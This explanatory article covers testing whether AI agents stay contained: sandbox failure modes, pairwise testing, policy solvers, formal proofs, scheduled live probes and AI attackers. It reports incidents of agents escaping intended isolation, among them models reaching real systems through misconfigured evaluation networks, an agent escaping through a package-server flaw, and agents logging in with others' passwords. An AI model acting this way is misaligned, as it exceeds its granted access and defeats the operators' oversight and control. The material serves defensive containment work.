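Failing closed can make a product unusable for legitimate users. After Codex switched to bubblewrap, its commands began failing on some Ubuntu systems because Ubuntu's security policy allowed `/usr/bin/bwrap`, but not the copy that came with Codex, to create user namespaces. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer), so Cowork did not work at all if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine and kept code execution inside it,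 so Claude can now help diagnose the failure.

Users may also respond to a strict sandbox by removing protection elsewhere. OpenAI's documentation gives a command that permits user namespaces on systems that block them. The command changes a setting for the whole machine, so it also lifts the restriction for programs unrelated to Codex. Before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users there had to approve nearly every command or choose a mode with no restrictions.

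The reporting agent can fail closed with little disruption. It runs on a few machines that the company controls, and if it doesn't start, staff wait for their figures while somebody repairs it. The choice is harder for a company whose product runs on millions of unfamiliar computers, but it can still require users to choose any weaker mode explicitly, as Codex does with its older Landlock sandbox.

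### Nine tests instead of 81

Testing every combination of conditions soon takes too long. Suppose the company runs the reporting agent only on three kinds of Linux host: a server, a container (an isolated environment that shares the host's kernel) and WSL2 (the newer way to run Linux on Windows). If the target, the start, the host and bubblewrap each have three possible values, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations.

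Pairwise testing covers every pair of values instead. There are six ways to choose two of the four conditions, and each choice gives 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, so there are 54 pairs. One test covers six of them. At least 54 ÷ 6 = 9 tests are therefore necessary, and these nine are enough:

| Test | Target | Start | Host | Bubblewrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absent | First start | Server | Current |
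| 2 | Absent | Restart | Container | Old |
| 3 | Absent | After upgrade | WSL2 | Missing |
| 4 | Present | First start | Container | Missing |
| 5 | Present | Restart | WSL2 | Current |
| 6 | Present | After upgrade | Server | Old |
| 7 | Link | First start | WSL2 | Old |
| 8 | Link | Restart | Server | Missing |
| 9 | Link | After upgrade | Container | Current |

If the sandbox fails whenever the target is a link and bubblewrap is missing, test 8 will find the fault. The nine tests will miss a fault that occurs only when the target is absent, bubblewrap is old and the agent is starting for the first time. Every pair of these values appears in some test, but no test contains all three. The nine tests cover 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values. Covering all 108 takes 27 tests.

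#### How many conditions interact in real failures?

*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that the agency's studies from 1999 to 2004 found that one or two factors caused most software failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software* reports that two interacting variables triggered 70% to 95% of failures, depending on the application, and that practically all failures involved no more than six.

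Kuhn, in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, lists six studies behind this pattern. They cover recalled medical devices, a web browser, a web server, a NASA database, network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance program. In each study, the largest number of factors that interacted to cause a failure was between four and six. The faults arose naturally in all but the collision-avoidance program, where researchers planted them. Kuhn describes the evidence as "certainly not conclusive".

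The results support pairwise testing as a first step that requires few tests, but NIST considers it insufficient and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. Kuhn (2016) suggests in slides that testing and ordinary use remove the simple faults first, so the faults that remain in a mature sandbox may need more factors to trigger them. The studies also counted failures without measuring how hard anyone had searched for them. A rare combination may cause few accidents, but an attacker who knows about it can set it up deliberately.

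With only four conditions, covering every combination of four values means running all 81 tests, which may be affordable overnight. With more conditions, the savings become much larger. According to NIST, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to

*vᵗ log n*

for n conditions with v values each, when the tests cover every combination of t values. Adding a condition therefore costs little, but adding values or covering larger combinations costs much more. NIST has generated test sets for more than 2,000 conditions and advises keeping to fewer than about ten values for each.

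No such method can supply a value that nobody listed. The nine tests include a current, an old and a missing bubblewrap, but not a system that denies user namespaces, which was the condition in change 9250. Adding it as a fourth value raises the number of combinations to 108 but requires only three more pairwise tests. Teams can find missing values by reading a program's documented fallbacks and bug reports, since each describes a condition somebody has met.

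### Do random tests make builds unreliable?

Many developers distrust random tests because a build can fail after an unrelated change. MacIver (2015), in *The pain of randomized testing*, sympathises with them despite having created Hypothesis. About a quarter of the failed builds of Hypothesis itself were false alarms from random testing. But Hypothesis has to test whether its own search finds counterexamples, so an unlucky search looks like a bug. When people test other software with Hypothesis, the search may miss a real bug but will rarely report one that isn't there.

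If the administrator of a containment test finds a file that the agent should not have been able to write, the breach is real, however unlikely the sequence that caused it. False alarms are more likely to come from slow machines. By default, Hypothesis allows each example 200 milliseconds and may report an error if it takes longer. Starting a sandbox often takes longer than that, so the team should raise the limit and treat timeouts as inconclusive.

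Speed is a more serious objection. If each random sequence needs a disposable machine that takes three seconds to build, 100 sequences need five minutes for setup alone. Even 100 sequences may be far too few, since Hypothesis has found new bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, only after several million examples.

Fixing the seed makes builds repeatable, but MacIver objects that it only hides the bugs the chosen inputs miss. *Property Testing Like AFL*, a post on the software engineering blog Made of Bugs, adds that even a small change to the code that generates inputs can alter every later input, so a developer may cause failures in unrelated tests.

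Both recommend running the search separately from the build. Each build runs a fixed set of saved examples, which is fast and gives the same result every time. A separate job keeps generating new sequences, and when one fails, the team adds its shrunk form to the fixed set. For the reporting agent, the fixed set might contain the nine pairwise tests, the two-step symbolic link attack and every breach the search has found.

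Made of Bugs suggests that developers can then deal with new failures when it suits them. That works for most bugs, but a breach found by the search probably also exists in the version staff use. The company should therefore treat it as a fault in the live system and decide whether to stop the agent until somebody fixes it.

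## Can policy analysis or formal proof replace attack tests?

Random search tries far more requests than a person would write by hand, but it still leaves most possible requests untried. Where an enforcement point follows a written access policy, a program can check the policy against every possible request without sending any. It translates the policy into a logical formula, and a solver looks for values that make the formula true. The solver either finds a request that the policy allows but should not, or proves that no such request exists.

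AWS, Amazon's cloud business, does this many millions of times a day with a tool called Zelkova. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described the tool in 2018. An AWS policy is a set of statements that allow or deny actions. AWS refuses any request that no statement allows, and one deny statement overrides every statement that allows the same request. If A₁, A₂ and so on describe the requests that each allow statement covers, and D₁, D₂ and so on those that each deny statement covers, the policy allows a request exactly when this formula is true:

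*(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)*

### A policy with two rules

Suppose the company gives the reporting agent some of Amazon's file storage. The agent should be able to write only to files under `reports/scratch/`. A developer who is mainly worried about the approved reports writes two rules:

```text
allow   agent   putObject   reports/*
deny    agent   putObject   reports/final/*
```

The action `putObject` writes a file, and the asterisk stands for any characters. Let r be the name of the file. For write requests from the agent, the policy's formula reduces to

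*(r starts with "reports/") ∧ ¬(r starts with "reports/final/").*

To look for a breach, the team adds the condition that the file is outside the scratch folder:

*¬(r starts with "reports/scratch/").*

The solver now searches for a name that starts with `reports/` but not with either of the longer prefixes. One answer is `reports/templates/march`, so the policy is wrong. The file doesn't have to exist for the solver to find its name. An attack test that tried to overwrite an approved report would have passed.

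The developer changes the first rule to allow only `reports/scratch/*`. A breach would now require a write to a name that both starts with `reports/scratch/` and does not start with it. This is impossible, so the policy allows no such write, whatever files the company creates later.

Backes and colleagues give a similar example from a university. One rule lets everyone read all the files in a course folder, and another stops students from reading the exam answers. The policy exposes files that neither rule mentions, such as the class list. People outside the university can also read the whole folder, including the answers, because the second rule applies only to students.

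A solver can also try leaving information out of a request. In another of their examples, a message queue should accept messages only from a source called `mytopic`. One version of the policy requires the source to be `mytopic`. The other uses an operator with a slightly different meaning:

*(the request states a source) ⇒ (the source is mytopic)*

A request that states no source satisfies this condition, so anyone can send a message. A test message from the wrong source would be refused under both versions, but Zelkova marks the second as open to the world.

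These checks avoid the undecidability that Harrison and colleagues proved, because they examine one fixed policy rather than every policy that later commands could produce. They can still be slow when a policy has many wildcards. Zelkova runs three solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. It answered 99% of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. If the solvers run out of time, or the policy uses a feature that Zelkova does not support, the answer is "unknown". A team should treat "unknown" like an inconclusive attack test and block the change.

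### Checking each change to a policy

AWS customers can run such checks through IAM Access Analyzer. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes one that compares two versions of a policy and fails if the new version allows anything the old one did not. In its example, the old policy lets users start and stop only the virtual servers labelled with their own name. The new policy lists the same actions but omits that condition, so the check fails. The check needs only the text of the policies, so a team can run it on a proposed change before deploying it.

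A comparison with the previous version passes if both versions have the same flaw. If the reporting agent could already overwrite the templates, a change that left this access in place would not be flagged for it. AWS therefore also supports comparison with a reference policy, which typically allows a broad range of requests in one statement and denies the dangerous ones in another. The company's reference policy could deny the agent every write outside the scratch folder. Any later policy that allowed such a write would fail because it would be more permissive than the reference.

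A second check fails if a policy grants any listed action, such as turning off an audit log. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* adds a third, which tests for public access to a resource.

Zelkova had to work with an existing policy language. AWS later created Cedar, an open-source language for permissions inside applications, and designed it for automated analysis from the start. AWS contrasts this analysis with the usual tests of single cases, such as whether Alice can view a document, which catch only obvious problems. Amazon now also uses Cedar in AgentCore, its service for running AI agents, where Cedar policies determine which tool calls can pass through a gateway.

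For the charting service that added `publish_chart`, a developer might write these Cedar rules, using names chosen for the company's own application:

```text
permit (principal == Agent::"reporting",
        action == Action::"call",
        resource in Service::"charting");

forbid (principal == Agent::"reporting",
        action == Action::"call",
        resource == Tool::"publish_chart");
```

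These rules have the same fault as the storage policy. If the service adds a tool called `email_chart`, the agent can call it. A check that the rules permit no tool other than `draw_chart` would fail even before the service had built another one. The developer could then permit only `draw_chart`. That would limit which tools the agent can call, but not what `draw_chart` does on the service's own machines.

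### From the policy to the running system

A solver checks only the policy text it is given. The team may analyse the policy in its code repository while the live system uses a different one, perhaps because an administrator edited the live version during an outage. AWS also considers both the user's policy and the resource's policy when it decides on a request, so the storage folder's policy could let the agent write a file even if the agent's policy does not. A check of the agent's policy alone would miss this.

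Sometimes nothing enforces the policy. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, lets operators write network policies that limit which connections a container can make. Its documentation warns that a network policy has no effect without a controller that implements it, but Kubernetes still stores the policy and shows it when an operator lists policies. Suppose the company runs the reporting agent in a container and writes a policy that permits connections only to the database. A solver could correctly prove that the policy permits no other connections, but without a controller the agent could still connect to any server on the internet.

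An attack test would expose this by attempting one connection from the agent's container to a test server. As a positive control, a container that the policy does not restrict would connect to the same server. If both connections succeed, the policy isn't working.

The program that enforces a correct policy can also misread it. In the bug that INCIBE described, analysis of the empty domain list would have indicated that the agent could reach nothing.

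The solver's version of the rules must also be correct. The pattern `ab*bc` does not match `abc`, even though that name starts with `ab` and ends with `bc`, because the pattern needs two separate b's. Zelkova's formula excludes that name explicitly. A company that built its own analyser for PostgreSQL would risk larger mistakes. If its developers believed, as several users on the mailing lists did, that revoking a default privilege in one schema takes effect, the analyser would wrongly report that the agent could not call new functions. The test that creates a function and calls it does not depend on anyone's understanding of the rule.

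Finally, the agent may use a route that the policy doesn't cover. Analyzing the reporting role's permissions would not reveal that the agent could log in with another identity's password, as agents did in the trials by Kaya and colleagues.

### Proofs about the enforcing code

Some of these gaps are in the software that enforces the policy, and formal verification can close some of those. Formal verification means writing a precise specification of what a program should do and proving mathematically that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof.

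For decades, formal proof was too expensive for most software. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls other programs' access to memory and devices. The proof for its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about half a working day for each line of code.

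AI has since made proofs much less work to produce. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing them suits language models because a checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work, a collaboration with the company Theorem, took a few weeks.

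EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what the proofs cover. Developers had already written 239 small test programs for these libraries, for use in fuzzing, which feeds software large numbers of generated inputs. Claude proved that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, on any input smaller than 64 MB. The proofs assume that:

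- the program runs on a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory
- the program is one self-contained file, compiled for RISC-V processors
- Linux behaves as it does in the researchers' model.

Claude patched some bugs along the way and could not prove some targets. The proofs don't cover parts of a library that the 239 programs never use. They also don't rule out a wrong result that causes no crash and violates no assertion.

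That last limit matters most for containment. A database that never crashed would satisfy a no-crash specification even if it accepted every INSERT from every role. Such proofs are still useful for enforcement code, because an attacker can sometimes use a memory error to bypass an otherwise correct permission check.

Other recent work proves properties closer to what a user wants. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AI agents to verify the main software library behind Signal, an encrypted messaging system. The properties include forward secrecy, which means that stealing today's keys does not reveal earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the library's unmodified machine code. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that specify the properties and describe how the processor behaves.

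A proof about a library compiled for RISC-V does not apply to the same library compiled for another type of processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, which is far more common than RISC-V and harder to model. The proof doesn't rely on the compiler being free of bugs, because it starts from the compiled program.

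As proofs become easier to produce, choosing what to prove takes more of the effort. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude write a formal description of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A few short prompts produced 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not prove the toolkit correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but notes that verified systems can still have bugs and that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

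A proof that PostgreSQL implements its documented permission rules perfectly would not show that an agent is contained. The proof would have held on day 30, when those rules let the reporting agent call `recalculate_totals`.

### Dividing the work

The best argument for analysis is that an attacker needs only one request that the testers missed. A solver covers every request within the policy language, and it usually answers faster than a test can start a sandbox. But *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 conference talk whose speakers had built a simplified version of Zelkova, argued that access policies probably don't need formal guarantees. That seems reasonable for a policy with two plain rules, which a careful reviewer can check by hand. It is less convincing for the message queue policy, where the safe and unsafe versions differ by one operator.

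Attack tests, by contrast, have the advantage of not requiring anyone to describe the system correctly first. A test request passes through the software and settings that are actually in place, including any the team has forgotten or misunderstood. Most of the failures described so far involved something the team had forgotten or misunderstood.

| Fault | Policy analysis | Attack test |
|---|---|---|
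| The rules allow a file name nobody considered | Finds it | Finds it only by trying such a name |
| The live policy differs from the analysed one | Misses it | Finds it if the difference affects a request in the test |
| Nothing enforces the policy | Misses it | Finds it with one forbidden request |
| The agent can use another identity's password | Misses it | Finds it only by using the password |

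For the storage folder, the company could use the solver to check file names and attack tests to check everything between the policy and the files. It would analyse both the policy in the repository and the one downloaded from the live account. It could then run only a few attack tests, but these should go through the agent's own tools and include names that the enforcing software might handle differently from the solver.

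The two methods are most informative when their results differ. If the solver finds a forbidden request that the policy allows, the team can send that request through `run_as_agent`. If the write fails, some other layer blocked it, but the policy still needs correcting because that layer may not always be there. If an attack succeeds although the solver found no way for the policy to allow it, rewriting the rule won't help, so the team has to find out whether the live policy differs from the one the solver checked, whether anything enforces it, and which identity the agent used.

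## When and where must the tests run?

A test result describes the system at the moment the test ran. Teams usually run tests when a developer submits a code change, called a commit, because these changes introduce most bugs in a feature. But containment can also break while the agent's code stays the same. The migration on day 30 changed the shop's software, not the agent's, and gave the reporting agent a way to alter orders. A team that ran tests only on commits to the agent's repository would have run none that day.

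### Changes that arrive without a commit

| Change | Where it appears | What can start the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code, prompts or policy files | A commit in the agent's repository | The commit |
| Database migration | A commit in another team's repository | The other team's build, or the database |
| Permission granted by hand during an outage | Only in the live database | The database, or a schedule |
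| New kernel or bubblewrap package | The machine's update log | The agent's next start |
| New tool on a remote server | The server's list of tools | The harness's next connection |
| A partner's network settings | The partner's systems | The start of each run |
| New model | A changed line, or nothing if the provider keeps the same name | The provider's announcement |

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, describes the same difficulty for language models built into products such as clinical research platforms. A new model version, an edited prompt template or an updated set of documents can alter a feature's behaviour without any visible change to the product's code. Zhou recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests after each such update.

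Containment tests need a longer list of triggers, because permissions, kernels and networks can change too. A new model matters less to the existing tests. The `run_as_agent` helper leaves the model out, so changing the model doesn't affect the result of a scripted attack unless the upgrade also changes the harness or the tools. Adding attacks is a better response to a new model, since it may try routes that no earlier model tried.

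PostgreSQL can report many of the changes that people make by hand. When somebody creates a table or function, or changes a permission on one, an event trigger can run code that notifies the team's test system. But event triggers do not run for changes to roles. If an administrator adds the agent's role to the group that owns the orders table, the tests will not start until the next scheduled run.

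Security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, according to OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident at the company. Suppose an administrator adds the agent's role to a group called `analysts` so that it can read a new view. Two weeks later, a colleague makes that group the owner of the orders table. Each change looks reasonable to the person reviewing it, but together they let the agent delete orders. A test run after the second change would find the problem without anyone having to connect the two.

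### Evaluation environments with an open connection

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that test environments it had believed to be sealed were connected to the internet. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had built them for capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find hidden text. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this was false because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had noticed.

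Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and on 30 July reported three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, a single run from January 2026 that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Other companies' models were also affected. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that a misconfiguration at Irregular had let its models reach the internet during exercises meant to be isolated. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) summarises further disclosures about Meta and Google models.

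The partner's account, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, confirms that internet access was unintentionally available, but does not give the number of incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who objected that an outside reader could not falsify anything in Irregular's account. According to EconoTimes, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, and cited time pressure. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

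The model's prompt included the containment claim "no internet access", which had not been tested in a way that could have shown it to be false. According to Anthropic, carefully validating every internet access path before the evaluations began is one of the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself.

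Waiting for something to go wrong was a poor substitute for that check. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Suppose that a connected environment produces an incident in exactly one run out of 10,000, and that the runs are independent. The chance that a batch of 3,000 runs finishes without an incident is then

*(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.74.*

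About three batches in four would look perfectly safe. An attempt to open a connection, by contrast, would have succeeded in the first run.

### What a connectivity test would have caught

A connectivity test like the one for Kubernetes network policies would try to connect to a test server from the agent's environment, built exactly as for the real run, and from an unrestricted machine as the positive control. It should try the server by name and then by numeric address, because a network may block name lookups but still carry traffic. It should also try any proxy listed in the environment's settings. The server's own log provides the independent observation.

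This test would very probably have caught the fault in Irregular's environments. The connection was open, so the models could get out without breaking anything. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The test has to be repeated before every run, since testing only a sample of runs could miss the faulty setup. Irregular varies the parameters between experiments, so one environment may be sealed while the next is not. Recording a connection attempt at the start of each run would also have shown directly which runs were connected. Anthropic instead had to search transcripts afterwards, and its first search missed some of the connected runs.

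After the name of a fictional target in one exercise matched a real website, Irregular also proposed checking for such overlaps before each run, because people keep registering new domains. Woodward pointed out to The Record that this addresses only domains that became relevant after somebody wrote the exercise. The check is also less important than the connectivity test, because the model could not have reached the website if the network had been closed.

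#### OpenAI's package server

A connectivity test would not have been enough in the incident at OpenAI, which had a different cause and happened in the company's own research environment. Agents there could install software packages through Artifactory, an internal server that fetched packages for them. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent that had gained full control of its virtual machine tried to reach the internet, but the network controls blocked it. The agent then got out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory. A direct connection test would have passed because the controls would have blocked that connection too.

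The team could improve the test by asking each permitted service to fetch a page from the outside server, but this may find only known weaknesses. After an earlier compromise, OpenAI rebuilt the Artifactory server on 6 July and blocked the vulnerable paths it knew about. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed that day. Less than 36 hours later, agents reached a public website through it by another method. A regression test that repeated the old requests could have passed between the rebuild and that breach.

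Another test could have exposed the danger even if the team did not know about the vulnerability. Fokou's evaluations assume that an attacker already controls the model, and a team can make the same assumption about a supporting service. The team would log in to the package server and try to contact an outside address that the server does not need for packages. This would presumably have worked, because agents later used Artifactory to relay requests to arbitrary addresses. The result would not have proved that an agent could get out, but it would have shown that containment depended entirely on Artifactory having no flaws.

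OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new network controls for this weakness, designed so that compromising one workload or one supporting service does not by itself give unauthorised access to the internet. A test that starts from the supporting service can show if these controls fail. The reporting agent can connect only to the database, so its operator should similarly test which outside addresses the database server can reach.

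#### When the connection is deliberate

Connectivity tests have nothing to detect if the operator wants the agent to be online. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access during an evaluation in July so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Some models used outside services in ways the institute had not authorised. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks in scope but did not include instructions on how the agents could use the open internet.

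The institute wanted the agents to stay within the exercise, but an open internet connection does not enforce that. An operator could allow only a few download sites through a proxy and test that connections to all other sites are blocked. If the agent needs the whole internet, the operator has to rely on instructions and monitoring, and should not call this containment.

### What the laboratories now require

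Anthropic set out new rules on 31 August for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, a cyber evaluation must run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys must stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators should verify this configuration before every evaluation. Before starting, they should also have the model itself look for ways out of the sandbox, under close human supervision.

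Under the rules, Anthropic now prefers prompts that say "You should not access the internet" to ones that say "You do not have internet access." If the network turns out to be open, the second wording is false and may make the model less likely to treat the systems it reaches as real, while the instruction still applies. The instruction makes the prompt safer when isolation fails, but it does not verify that the isolation works.

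Anthropic's own sandboxes needed the checks too. The company searched recent transcripts from its internal evaluations and found various misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was investing in automation that uses its models to test its boundaries continuously against simulated attacks. The reason, according to its technical report, is that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough when the environment keeps changing. OpenAI is also adding automated probers, which regularly test whether controls work, and tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when touched.

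Anthropic's rule catches a fault that exists when a run begins, while continuous testing can also catch one that appears during the run. Both companies have described what they intend to do, but not how many faults the new checks find or miss. Irregular has promised a white paper on safe evaluations, but as of early November it had no publication date.

A company that relies on a partner's environment can test it without waiting for such standards. Its own harness can start each run with the connectivity test and withhold the task from the model if the connection succeeds. Even if the partner runs the same test, the company then has its own result and does not have to rely on the partner's assurance.

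### A schedule for the reporting agent

The company cannot run everything after every change. Slow tests delay developers, and some conditions exist only in the live system. It could divide the work like this:

| When | What runs | If a test fails or is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Each commit that affects the agent or the database | Fast attack tests on a disposable database, saved examples, lists of tools and functions, policy analysis | The change waits |
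| Before each deployment | The full suite, including restarts, upgrades and all 81 combinations of conditions | The release waits |
| Each time the agent starts | A short check inside its real environment | The agent does not start |
| About once an hour | Probes of the live system with harmless markers | The agent stops and the team receives an alert |

The first row includes commits in other teams' repositories. The shop's developers would run the attack tests on their own migration and would find the problem with `recalculate_totals` before it reached any real orders. Zhou suggests a similar division, with small tests on each code change, larger batches to decide whether a version goes to production, and selected tests rerun on live configurations.

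#### What the tiers cost

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, provides a reference for cost. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK*, describe three tiers of tests:

| Tier | When it runs | Time and cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with simulated model responses | Every commit | Seconds |
| Tests with real models | Daily, and on request for proposed changes | Under 5 minutes, $0.50 to $3 |
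| Benchmarks | On request | Hours, $100 to $1,000 |

These tests measure whether the agent works, not whether it is contained, but their prices help in planning a containment suite. A team that makes 40 changes a day would pay between $20 and $120 a day to run the second tier on every change, and at most $3 to run it once a day.

Most attack tests belong in the tier that uses the fewest resources, because they do not need a model. They do need a real enforcement point, so the main overhead for the reporting agent is the time it takes to start databases and sandboxes.

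#### A check that can block the start

The start check has to be quick, since staff may be waiting for an answer. It should also keep the table owner's password off the agent's machine, where the agent might find and use it, as agents did in the trials by Kaya and colleagues.

A heartbeat can replace the usual positive control. A separate service, which the agent cannot reach, logs in as the owner every minute and writes the current time into a marker table. If the agent can read a recent time from the table, then the table exists and the owner was able to write to it moments ago. The check can then proceed:

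```text
build the agent's environment as for a real session

inside it, with the agent's credentials:
    read the heartbeat                   # less than 2 minutes old
    turn off the read-only default
    insert a row into the marker table   # must return 42501
    connect to the test server           # must fail
    list the tools                       # must match the declared list

outside it:
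    the marker table has no new row
    the test server's log shows the control machine, not the agent

if anything differs, or 20 seconds pass:
    do not start the agent
```

The check must run in the environment the agent is about to use. If the launcher tested one container and then built another for the agent, the second could have different network settings. The launcher should also run the check after a restart or an automatic recovery, when there may be nobody watching.

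Under this design, if the heartbeat service or the test server breaks, the agent will not start, even if the agent's containment is intact. The company can accept that delay for the reporting agent.

#### How often to check again

A check that passes at the start of a run becomes less reliable as the run continues. In the four incidents that Anthropic examined, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An administrator could open a network or grant a permission long after such a run began.

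If the company probes the live system every T minutes, a fault that appears at a random time and persists goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average and T minutes at most, not counting the time the probe takes. With hourly probes, the average is half an hour.

Temporary faults are harder to catch. A probe that runs every *T* minutes catches a fault lasting *d* minutes with probability *d/T*, if *d* is less than *T*. If an administrator grants the agent write permission for ten minutes during an outage, an hourly probe has a five in six chance of missing it. An event trigger would help because it responds to the grant itself.

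The company should vary the time of each probe within the hour. If a maintenance job opens the network every night from 02:00 to 02:10, a probe that always runs at half past will never detect it. One that runs at a random minute has a one-in-six chance of detecting it each night, and about a 92% chance of detecting it at least once in two weeks.

### Why a test copy is not enough

Attack tests are safest on a copy of the system, but a copy can have different permissions. PostgreSQL's usual backup program, `pg_dump`, saves one database, including the permissions on its tables and functions. It doesn't save roles or their group memberships, which belong to the whole server, so a team that restores the backup has to recreate them separately, often from a script. If an administrator added the agent's role to the owners' group by hand, the copy may lack that change and pass every test.

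Networks differ even more. The copy may run in another part of the company's network, behind a different firewall and with a different package server. Emergency changes usually affect only the live system.

The team can measure part of this gap without attacking anything. The query from the earlier test, which lists every function the agent can call, only reads PostgreSQL's catalog, so it is safe to run on the live database. The team can run it on both the copy and the live database and compare the results, and do the same for table permissions, group memberships and PostgreSQL versions. Any difference means a pass on the copy may not apply to the live system. These comparisons don't cover the network or the agent's route to the database, which only a live probe can test.

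### Attacking production without harming it

A production probe has to be harmless even if it succeeds, because it tests whether an attack can succeed. The simplest probe repeats the earlier attack test on a new, disposable marker table that the separate service owns and observes. The table should be in the same schema as the real tables, since default permissions can differ between schemas.

A marker table cannot reveal that somebody has granted the agent permission on the real orders table alone. For that, the probe can send a command that would change nothing:

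```sql
DELETE FROM public.orders WHERE false;
```

No row satisfies the condition, but PostgreSQL still checks whether the role may delete from the table. If the role lacks permission, PostgreSQL returns error 42501. Otherwise it reports that it deleted zero rows, so the team learns of the breach without losing any orders. As before, the probe must first switch off the read-only default, or it may get error 25006 instead. The team should also check the table for statement-level triggers, which can run even when no row changes.

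TRUNCATE has no harmless form because it always empties the whole table, so the team should try it only on marker tables. For real tables, the team can use PostgreSQL's `has_table_privilege` function to check whether the agent's role has the TRUNCATE permission. This check does not test the agent's own route, but no test result would justify the risk of running TRUNCATE on a real table.

Detecting leaks requires a different kind of marker, such as the fake customer record suggested earlier for testing remote tools. Zhou likewise recommends seeding test data with made-up names and record numbers in realistic formats. The company could keep one such record in the live database and search outgoing messages and published charts for the name. A probe can also try to send it to the company's test server, because the record contains nothing private. The company must exclude the fake customer from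 its accounts so that the finance team doesn't mistake any fake order for a real one.

Probes also generate alarms. A refused write from the reporting agent may look like an attack to the security team, and if it happens every hour, they will start to ignore it. Each probe should carry an identifier that the team can match to the schedule. The monitoring system should still record each probe and raise an alarm for any similar attempt without a valid identifier. The marker table then also helps detect unauthorized write attempts between probes, since neither staff nor the agent has a legitimate reason to write to it.

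Responding well to an alarm that has an innocent explanation is harder. On 27 June, nearly two weeks before agents used the second Artifactory flaw, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation that was using Artifactory to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

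The company should therefore decide in advance what a failed probe triggers, and automate the first step. For the reporting agent, a program should block new logins by setting the agent's PostgreSQL role to NOLOGIN. It must also end existing sessions, which that setting leaves open. Somebody can then investigate while the agent is offline, and restart it only after the same probe, sent through the same route, returns 42501.

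## Should an AI model play the attacker, and what do its failures to break out show?

Every probe in that schedule repeats an attack someone has already thought of. A language model can look for others. The team gives it the reporting agent's access and tells it to change a row in a permanent table by any means. If it succeeds, the claim is false, just as with a scripted probe. If it fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the cause may have nothing to do with the database's permissions.

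Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to escape from containers that can be escaped, in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. They built 18 container environments, each with a known weakness, and told models to break out and read a file on the machine outside. The models did not know which weakness was present. A script for each environment proved that escape was possible, so every failed try was a false pass. Anthropic's large Opus model failed in 51% of its tries and the smaller Haiku in 82%. An operator who tested one of these containers with a single Haiku run would usually have concluded that it was safe.

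### What a model adds to scripted probes

| | Scripted probe | AI attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Sends the same commands every time | May take a different route on each try |
| Cost | Mostly the time to start a database or sandbox | Often about $1 a try in the container study, plus supervision |
| Range of ideas | What the team wrote down | Whatever the model knows or can work out |
| Diagnosis | One command and one result code | A long transcript that somebody has to read |

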